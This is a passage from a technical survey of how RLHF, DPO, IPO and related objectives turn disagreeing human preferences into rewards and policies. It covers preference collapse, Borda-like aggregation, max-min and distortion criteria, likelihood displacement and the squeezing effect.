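The proof also assumes that two strategies have exactly the same average advantage with probability zero, which excludes the case that matters most for diversity. With a 0-or-1 reward, two methods that always succeed earn the same reward every time, so the paper's formula for GRPO gives them identical average advantages. The theorem therefore does not show that one of them must disappear. The softmax calculation suggests that the more common one would still gain, but more and more slowly as errors become rare.

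Theorem 2 gives the minimum number of usable strategies needed to reach a given accuracy. Suppose a test has N questions with different answers, and the model starts with at least m strategies for each. At accuracy P, the total number of usable strategies must be at least a constant times m · N^(P−γ), where γ is the chance that a strategy for one question produces the answer to another. The argument is that a correct answer identifies its question, so a model that answers many questions correctly needs enough strategies to distinguish those questions.

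According to the paper, accuracy collapses because, by Theorem 1, the number of strategies falls below this minimum. The paper's own constants do not support this. The minimum is at most about 2N^P for N questions at accuracy P, and the proof counts strategies for different questions separately. For the 30 questions of the 2026 AIME at 43% accuracy, the minimum is at most about 9 strategies, but a policy with just one strategy per question has 30. The two proofs also contradict each other, because Theorem 1 requires one strategy to take over within the same early steps in which the proof of Theorem 2 assumes that no text's probability changes much. This contradiction does not imply that accuracy must fall.

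Accuracy did collapse on AIME 2026, where a Qwen model and a Phi model improved and then deteriorated abruptly under all five training methods the paper compared, including GRPO with a KL penalty. Under a third theorem, such a penalty cannot prevent concentration if the gap in rewards is large enough relative to β. Accuracy did not collapse in the same way on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. The paper notes that Theorem 2 does not apply there because different questions share the same few answers.

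The best evidence that a model does worse when it loses strategies comes from the paper's remedy, Mesh Learning. This gives the model four suggested methods for each training problem and penalizes the model if some become more probable much faster than others. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best of the five ordinary training methods, and its pass@128 was 32.6 points higher with Mesh Learning. Adding the suggested methods to ordinary GRPO left its score at 43.3%, so the improvement depended on keeping the methods in balance. The single-attempt scores come from only four attempts at each of 30 problems, but Mesh Learning also led on the other benchmarks.

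Losing a second correct method should not by itself make the first one fail, but accuracy could still fall if the model began using the dominant method on problems where it does not work. This would fit Yang's finding that a trained model often repeated the same wrong result on problems it could no longer solve. Labeling the methods in failed answers before and after the collapse would test this explanation. If the same failures appeared across all methods, unstable updates would be a more likely cause.

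## When the reward is fitted to people who disagree

In the previous section's example, two answers earned the same reward because a program had marked both correct. Human judgments rarely rate two good answers equally. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% for trained labelers. A reward model turns any uneven split in their votes into a difference in reward, so training treats the less popular answer as worse.

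### From votes to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. If a share p of people prefer y₁, that difference is

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log(p / (1 − p))

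Developers fit the scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. (Direct preference optimization also relies on the Bradley-Terry model.)

Suppose a prompt asks for a drink suggestion, and 70% of people prefer an answer that suggests coffee to one that suggests tea. Coffee's reward is then higher by log(7/3), or about 0.85. By the target formula, training multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(0.85/β), which is the same as the odds of the vote raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, the target gives the majority's answer these shares:

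| Share of votes | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.9999% | 100% |

At β = 1 the target gives each answer its share of the vote, and at any smaller β it gives the majority answer more than its share. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of people prefer it.

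β = 1 is special here because Bradley-Terry rewards come in fixed units, the log odds of a vote. An algorithm that rescales rewards during training breaks this connection, and so does a reward model that overfits its data. If overfitting doubled coffee's lead to 1.7, a developer would need β = 2 to get back to 70%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β may partly serve to correct such errors.

### Preference matching

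Xiao and colleagues call a policy preference matching if it gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With two answers, each one's probability equals its share of the votes. They ask for this only on prompts that have no single correct answer. In one of their examples, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and the right decision depends on whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that always names the more popular dish would hide the difference.

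The standard objective misses this target even with a perfect reward model, because its best policy also depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model suggests tea 90% of the time, the best policy at β = 1 suggests coffee only 21% of the time, although 70% of people prefer it. For each β, only one reference split gives the right result. At β = 0.5, for example, the best policy suggests coffee 70% of the time only if the reference model suggests it 30% of the time. A reference model can't be expected to have the required split on every prompt.

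In extreme cases, the bias becomes what Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, where the policy gives almost no probability to an answer that some people prefer. They derive it from the target formula when either the reference model gives one answer nearly all the probability or β is small. A small β usually suppresses the minority's answer, as in the table above, but a lopsided reference model can suppress the majority's. If the reference model suggests tea 99% of the time, coffee, the majority's choice, gets 2.3% of the target at β = 1.

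Xiao and colleagues mainly claim that preference collapse can happen even with a KL penalty. They also prove the case without the penalty, but call it almost trivial. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents their result as a theorem about training without the penalty.

Xiao and colleagues checked whether reference models are lopsided in practice by sampling pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open-weight models from Meta. In most pairs, one answer was far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. But the test compares the probabilities of individual texts, not of the opinions they express. A model could suggest tea half the time but spread those suggestions over thousands of long wordings, each far less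 probable than a single short suggestion of coffee. The lopsided pairs don't establish that the reference model gives little probability to one of the opinions.

Changing the penalty to another f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL, would not remove the reference model's influence. Xiao and colleagues show that the optimal policy still multiplies each reference probability by a function of the reward. Their formula leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, but after restoring it, equally rewarded answers keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model. They also show that only the reverse KL makes the function exponential. With any other f-divergence, the policy generally fails to match the votes, even if the reference model is uniform and β = 1.

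### Deriving a penalty that matches preferences

To find a term that does produce preference matching, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an unknown function R of an answer's probability. For k possible answers, the policy maximizes Σ π_i [r_i + R(π_i)]. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so the derivative must be the same for every answer:

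r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = constant

A preference-matching policy also has r_i = log π_i + constant. Substituting this, and using the fact that R + πR′ is the derivative of πR, gives

d/dπ [π R(π)] = −log π + constant

Integrating both sides and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants don't change which policy is best, because C₁ and C₂/π, averaged over the answers, add the same amount, C₁ + k · C₂, to every policy's score. The average of −log π is the entropy, so the objective must be expected reward plus entropy. This is the entropy bonus discussed earlier, with η = 1 and no KL penalty.

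This objective has a serious flaw when applied to language, because it gives some probability to every string of tokens, and almost all strings are nonsense. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion two-token texts. If a good answer's reward were 20 points higher than that of any of these texts, it would have about 500 million times the weight of each one, but their combined weight would still be greater. In the experiments, OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty.

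Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and keep the KL penalty elsewhere. They tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A whole answer of a hundred tokens rarely has a probability that high, so the threshold presumably applies to individual tokens, but their proof is about whole answers.

They measured success by sampling two answers to a prompt and computing the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for them and the reward model's.

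| Model and method | β | Divergence from reward model's preferences | Entropy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 1 | 2.23 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, matching | 1 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard | 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.85 | 110 |
| OPT-1.3B, matching | 0.1 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 229 |

These are the largest improvements for each model, about 29% and 41%. On Llama-2-7B at β = 0.1, the divergence fell only from 1.53 to 1.33. The method also reduced the entropy it was meant to increase, and more than doubled the length of the answers. An entropy bonus on whole texts rewards length because every uncertain token adds to the total, which may explain part of the increase. The results show that the models matched the reward model's preferences between individual texts more closely, but they are not evidence that the models expressed a wider range of opinions.

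### What one score leaves out

Even a reward model that predicts every vote share discards information before policy training begins. A 70–30 vote for coffee over tea could come from 70 people who always prefer coffee and 30 who always prefer tea, or from 100 people who like both and choose coffee 70% of the time. The reward gap is 0.85 in both cases. Either drink suits everyone reasonably well in the second population, but in the first, suggesting coffee to a tea drinker is a mistake that the score doesn't reflect.

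A vote also doesn't record how much people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. The few who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it. We can put numbers on the example:

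| | Share of users | Value of grant information | Value of other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 80% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Low-income students | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The grant information is worth two and a half times as much on average, but the other content gets 80% of the votes. The reward model therefore scores the other content higher by log 4, or 1.39. If the reference model gives both options equal probability and β = 0.5, the best policy gives the grant information 6% of the time.

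Collecting more votes would not help. If the low-income students valued the information at 0.1 instead of 1, the votes would be identical, but the other content would have the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. They also show that ordinary reward fitting does recover it if, roughly, people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about the alternative.

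### Reward fitting as an election

When there are only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one most people prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are three or more, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

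The Borda winner can lose a direct vote against another option. Suppose 60% of people rank coffee first, tea second and juice last, while the other 40% rank tea first, juice second and coffee last. With coffee's reward set to 0, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to their votes gives the following results.

| | Wins against coffee | Wins against tea | Wins against juice | Average | Fitted reward | Share under preference matching | First choices |
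|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 38% | 60% |
| Tea | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 | 51% | 40% |
| Juice | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 | 11% | 0% |

Tea gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer coffee to tea. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the best policy suggests tea about 95% of the time. Single-reward training can therefore favor a compromise that everyone ranks first or second, even when a majority prefers another option.

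The example also shows a limit of preference matching. A policy that perfectly matches this reward model suggests juice 11% of the time, although juice is nobody's first choice, and suggests coffee much less often than people would choose it. The policy matches people's choices only if the Bradley-Terry model describes them well, which it often doesn't when the population mixes groups with opposed rankings.

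The result also depends on which pairs people compare. If no one had compared juice with anything, coffee would lead tea by 0.41. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that most studies of alignment as voting ignore this effect, either taking the data as given or assuming that all pairs are compared equally often.

Borda counting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the coffee drinkers claimed to prefer juice to tea, tea's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and coffee would win.

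Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer or that the labels follow different standards. They tested this on data where some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The predicted scores captured 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, and judging answers by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13%. The method detects disagreement without needing information about who disagrees. For questions of taste, however, choosing the answer with the highest worst-case score would favor bland answers over ones that some people love and others dislike.

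### Raising the reward of the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on how badly a pooled reward fits any one group. They model the fitted preferences as an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The bound is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences, and it is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share. They also prove a lower bound on how far the policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of the group's own best policy.

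They call this an impossibility result. It means a pooled reward can't give a distinctive group its own best policy, but no single policy can be best for two groups that want opposite answers. The averaging assumption can also fail. In the drinks example, the fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer tea to coffee, when only 40% do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related finding by Shirali and others that pooled reward training departs from the average of people's choice probabilities by an amount that depends on how much their preferences vary.

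Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences, and trained a single reward model on the groups' combined choices, varying each group's share. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted the first group's choices 72% of the time and the second's 42%, which is worse than random guessing.

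One alternative is to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. An algorithm sorts users into groups by assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then refitting each model to its users, and it repeats both steps. Training then repeatedly checks which group has the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. The method needs several comparisons from each user, labeled by who made them.

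GPT-4 judged the resulting policy against the original model, Tulu2-7B, on 50 prompts. By the minority's standards, the policy won 60% of the time, compared with 45% for the policy trained on the ten-to-one data. By the majority's standards, it won 57.5% of the time, compared with 55%. The gain for the minority is large, but 50 prompts are too few to establish a difference as small as the 2.5 points for the majority.

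In an earlier experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The policy trained on a single reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because neither group minded what the other wanted. When preferences conflict, helping the worst-off group leaves everyone else worse off.

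### How much average welfare is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether training on comparisons at least gives people good results on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people might get only half the average utility that was possible.

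In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and follows their own Bradley-Terry model. A person prefers x to y with probability σ(s · [u(x) − u(y)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and s measures how consistently people choose the answer they like more. (Gölz and colleagues write β for s, which has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.)

The losses come from the shape of σ. At s = 5, someone who likes one answer more by 0.2 picks it 73% of the time, and someone who likes it more by 1 picks it 99.3% of the time. The second preference is five times as strong, but its margin of wins over losses is only about twice as large. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee by 0.2, the other 30% prefer tea by 1, and everyone's less preferred drink has a utility of 0. Coffee wins 51.4% of comparisons, so a method that always picks the winner suggests only coffee. This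 gives an average utility of 0.14, while always suggesting tea would give 0.30, about 2.1 times as much.

If each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.5 at s = 5. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit given enough data. Nash learning does not use a reward score. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a vote, on average. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about s when s is large, roughly twice the minimum, even if nothing ties the policy to a reference model. When a KL limit does tie it to one, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. It can even be unlimited if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently.

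In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential result to a mismatch between the reference model and the distribution that supplied the answers for comparison. If the two are the same, and the method caps extreme rewards, the distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This is more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers than for those who reuse comparisons of another model's.

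Distortion does not measure the range of a policy's answers. In the coffee and tea example, the policy with the highest average utility always suggests tea.

### What share should a minority's answer get?

Researchers disagree about what a policy should do when people want different things. Suppose again that 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, and that everyone gives their favorite a utility of 1 and the other drink 0. Without a KL penalty, the main proposals lead to these results:

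| Aim | Probability of coffee | Utility for coffee drinkers | Utility for tea drinkers | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Nash learning | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Preference matching | 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The case for giving the majority's answer is that it pleases the most people. If everyone cares equally, it also has the highest average utility, which Gölz and colleagues aim to maximize. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms justify averaging utilities, though it notes that its notion of utility differs from the one in the relevant theorem. When some people care more than others, maximizing average utility can favor the minority's answer, as with the Pell Grant. It almost never favors a mixture, because mixing in an answer with lower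 average utility lowers the overall average.

Xiao and colleagues defend matching because people use language models to make decisions, and a model that outputs only the dominant view misinforms them about what others want. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, also criticize the standard objective because it rewards deterministic policies, and they treat alignment as learning a distribution from preferences. But matching often gives the wrong suggestion to someone who just wants a drink. Each coffee drinker gets tea 30% of the time and each tea drinker gets coffee 70% of the time, so 42% of all suggestions are wrong for the person who receives them. Matching makes more sense if the user wants to know what people in general prefer, or plans to choose among several suggestions.

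Supporters of Nash learning object to giving each answer a single score. As *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes, the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose one third of people rank coffee first, then tea, then juice. Another third rank tea first, then juice, then coffee, and the rest rank juice first, then coffee, then tea. Two-thirds of people then prefer coffee to tea, two-thirds prefer tea to juice, and two-thirds prefer juice to coffee. A reward model gives all three drinks the same score, so the best policy repeats the reference model's proportions. Nash learning gives each drink a probability of one third. But when one answer beats every other in a direct vote, even with a majority of 51%, Nash learning gives only that answer, so it protects minorities only when no such answer exists.

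Chakraborty and colleagues base the max-min aim on the egalitarian principle that a society should do the most for its worst-off members. In the table, this aim gives tea half the suggestions, and would do so even if only 1% of people preferred tea. It strongly protects a vulnerable minority, but it also gives great influence to any small group with unusual demands. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise a similar concern about average utility, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

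All of these aims treat people's preferences as the standard of success, which is wrong for questions of fact. If 70% of labelers choose a correct medical answer and 30% choose a common misconception, preference matching would repeat the misconception 30% of the time. Always giving the majority's answer works much better. If 101 labelers each had an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time. But if most labelers share a misconception, majority rule repeats it every time. Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting matching to questions of opinion, but a 70/30 split produces a reward gap of 0.85 whether people disagree about drinks or about medicine, so a developer needs something other than the votes to tell the two kinds of question apart.

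For questions of taste, a policy may not need to give everyone the same mixture. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies policies that take a user's groups as input, for example from account settings. Such a policy could give each of the coffee and tea drinkers above their favorite, raising average utility from 0.70 to 1. The paper's algorithm learns one policy for many overlapping groups from a single comparison per user. It guarantees every group the same worst-case distortion that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population, and the distortion approaches 1 for groups whose members share a favorite. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

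In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the policy's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A policy like this could give each user the same answer every time and still serve a wide range of tastes, so sampling repeatedly for one user would make it look like a collapsed model.

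## The objective implicit in direct preference methods

The method in the previous section fits a reward model to people's votes and then trains a policy on its scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the votes in a single step. Its loss has no separate reward or KL penalty, so we have to work out which distribution minimizes it.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the target formula, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

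r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The original formula turns a reward into its best policy, and this version turns a policy into the reward for which it is best. As in the ratio rule, Z cancels, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Let y_w be the answer that the labeler chose, let y_l be the rejected one, and define

h = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

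The quantity h is how far training has moved the log odds between the two answers. The Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice is σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function from the previous section. DPO minimizes the average of −log σ(βh) over the stored comparisons.

In the example where 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, the loss is lowest when σ(βh) = 0.7. At β = 0.1, this requires h = 8.5. If the reference model is evenly split, the trained model then gives coffee a probability of 99.98%, the same as under RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues, like Korbak and colleagues, say that RLHF's KL constraint prevents collapse, but again it does so only if β is large enough.

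The two methods share an optimum if the policy can represent any distribution, the comparisons cover every output it could give, and the best-fitting rewards are finite. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences correctly. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optima agree even without this assumption, because both methods then make the same error. The assumption still matters for whether the shared optimum reflects what people want. Real datasets often violate the conditions of full coverage and finite rewards.

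### When every label points the same way

If everyone prefers coffee to tea, σ(βh) should equal 1. No finite h achieves this, so the loss keeps falling as h grows, and the best policy never suggests tea, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this can happen even when people disagree, because a small sample can be unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one answer and only three people compare it with the other, all three choose it 51% of the time. If only one person judges each pair, the judgments for every pair are unanimous.

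β still affects how quickly the pressure fades. At β = 1, the gradient with respect to h falls to 2% of its initial strength once the odds have changed by a factor of 100. At β = 0.1, that takes a factor of about 10²⁰. A run of practical length therefore stops sooner with a large β, although the eventual optimum is the same. Shared weights can also limit the gap if similar prompts have conflicting labels.

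Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO on three comparisons among three answers, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A at every β they tried. They suggest that RLHF is less prone to this in practice because developers regularize reward models, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the KL penalty counteract them.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the distribution that supplied the data. This reward is never above 1. It leads to a squared loss for each comparison:

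(h − 1/(2β))²

With a unanimous label, h now has a finite target, which is 5 at β = 0.1. (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for β.) When labels conflict, the targets of 5 and −5 average out. A 70–30 vote gives h = 0.7 · 5 − 0.3 · 5 = 2. For an evenly split reference model, the probability of the majority's answer is:

| Share of votes | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
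|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 50.2% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 55% | 99.98% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 99.3% |

IPO keeps β effective, but a weak enough penalty still produces a narrow target. At β = 0.01, a unanimous label multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e^50. The loss also controls only how these odds change from the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can have zero IPO loss and still favor the rejected answer. At β = 0.1, this happens if the reference model assigned the rejected answer more than 148 times the probability of the preferred one, which is an ordinary difference between two long texts.

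### Probability that leaves both answers

Both losses depend only on h, so they fix the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a comparison but not their total. Suppose the reference model gives coffee 45%, tea 45% and juice 10%, and the data contain only a comparison of coffee with tea, in which coffee is always preferred. Under IPO at β = 0.1, any policy that makes coffee 148 times as likely as tea has zero loss. One such policy gives coffee 89% and juice 10%, while another gives juice 99%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar three-answer example with infinitely many solutions.

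*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) extends the example to an answer that the reference model would never produce. A policy can then minimize the loss even though its reverse KL from the reference model is unbounded. In RLHF, the KL penalty is computed on the policy's own samples, so moving probability to such an answer would incur a large penalty.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the probability of preferred answers falls while the preference loss improves. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of the opposite answer, "Yes", rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from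 99% to 3%, but much of it went to variants such as "yes", a change that hardly matters to a reader.

A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a vector for the token and a vector for the context. Displacement can happen, for example, when the token vectors are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No" and (−2, 1) for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the context vector changes the logits by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never".

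| | Yes | No | Never | No:Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 85% | 5% | 17:1 |
| After 1 unit | 46% | 53% | 0.4% | 126:1 |
| After 2 units | 87% | 13% | 0.01% | 928:1 |

The preference loss improves at every step because "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never". But "Never" resembles a stronger "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it toward "Yes". If each answer had its own freely adjustable logit, the same DPO step would always make the preferred answer more likely.

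For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. They add up the vectors for the positions in each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Training on the highest-scoring pairs sharply lowered the probability of preferred answers, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. IPO gave similar results, so a finite target for h does not prevent displacement.

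This effect can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests, but in more than 70% of the comparisons both answers were refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

### How rejecting a rare answer sharpens a policy

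Once the two answers in a comparison diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts. At a position in the rejected answer, a step that lowers the rejected token's probability raises each token's logit by ηπ, where η is the step size and π is the token's own probability, and then subtracts η from the rejected token's logit. Among the other tokens, the logits of the most probable ones therefore rise the most. The table shows one large step, with η = 2.

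| Token | Before | After rejecting D | After rejecting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87% | 48% |
| B | 20% | 9% | 37% |
| C | 9% | 3% | 13% |
| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

Rejecting D lowers its probability by less than 1 point, but B and C lose a combined 16 points, and all the lost probability moves to A. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. Rejecting A instead spreads probability over the other tokens. Ren and Sutherland argue that the squeezing effect helps explain why DPO works better on answers sampled from the current model, which tend to be more probable under that model, than on answers written by people or other models.

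They looked for the effect in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters by tracking the probabilities of preferred answers, rejected answers and paraphrases of both. All of these fell during DPO, while the log probability of the model's most likely tokens, measured at each position of the preferred answer, rose from −113 to −63. Probability therefore moved toward tokens that were already likely, whether or not a labeler had approved of them.

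Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary pipeline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. Before DPO, the ordinary pipeline had a slight advantage with both judges.

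Later work has looked more closely at the downward push:

- *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process images and text, traces squeezing to rejected answers that the model already finds unlikely. Their loss is small, but their gradients often remain too large.
- *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, with a score that identifies potentially harmful tokens before an update.
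- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most steeply. It proposes an optimizer that limits this growth.

Removing the downward push altogether may hurt generalization. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that the push had no clear effect on the behavior training eventually produced on familiar inputs, but that it shaped behavior on unfamiliar ones later in training. The paper suggests that the push may help DPO generalize better than imitation does.

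DPO can make preferred answers more likely, as Razin and colleagues' low-scoring pairs show. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably makes them less likely, because the average of log(π/π_ref) over preferred answers is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference model. The argument is correct if the preferred answers follow the reference model's distribution, but they don't have to.

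### Is DPO mode-seeking?

The answer depends on which KL divergence one means. DPO takes its target from an objective that penalizes the policy's distance from the reference model, measured by the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) reports that such a penalty usually gives the best alignment results but reduces diversity.

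In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) generalize DPO to K answers drawn from the reference model. A reward model gives each answer a share in proportion to exp(r/β), and the policy's shares depend on its probability ratios to the reference model. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares. As K goes to infinity, its gradient approaches that of the forward KL between the target and the policy, KL(π*‖π). Ji and colleagues conclude that a policy with limited capacity trained with DPO spreads its probability across the target's modes and the regions between them.

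The two views are compatible, because one concerns the penalty and the other the fit. But ordinary DPO uses two answers and one label, which is far from the limit in the proof. Forward KL also heavily penalizes a policy for dropping an answer that the target contains, whereas the pairwise loss does not account for answers missing from the data. In the drinks example, a policy that never suggested juice would also have zero IPO loss, and DPO would not penalize the omission either. It is therefore no safer to call DPO mass-covering than to call it mode-seeking.

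Ji and colleagues regard mode-seeking as an advantage, and their method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), reverses the direction of the divergence between the shares. They compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4 to judge each method's summaries against the ones people preferred in the dataset.

| Method | Training signal | Win rate |
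|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored comparisons | 30.5% |
| EXO | Stored comparisons | 55.0% |
| Generalized DPO | Reward model | 41.0% |
| EXO | Reward model | 64.0% |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | Reward model | 52.0% |

With stored comparisons, EXO has to treat each label as slightly uncertain, because its reverse KL would otherwise be infinite. This also gives h a finite target, so the first two rows differ in more than the direction of KL. The comparison between EXO and generalized DPO with a reward model isolates the effect of KL direction better. It suggests that reverse KL produces better summaries, but it doesn't measure how varied they are.

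Ji and colleagues also compared the policies' distributions over 256 continuations of one movie-review prompt. DPO gave too much probability to continuations that were rare under the reference model, while EXO closely matched the target among the common ones. This result fits the forward-KL account, though it comes from a single prompt.

### Changing the target or the fit

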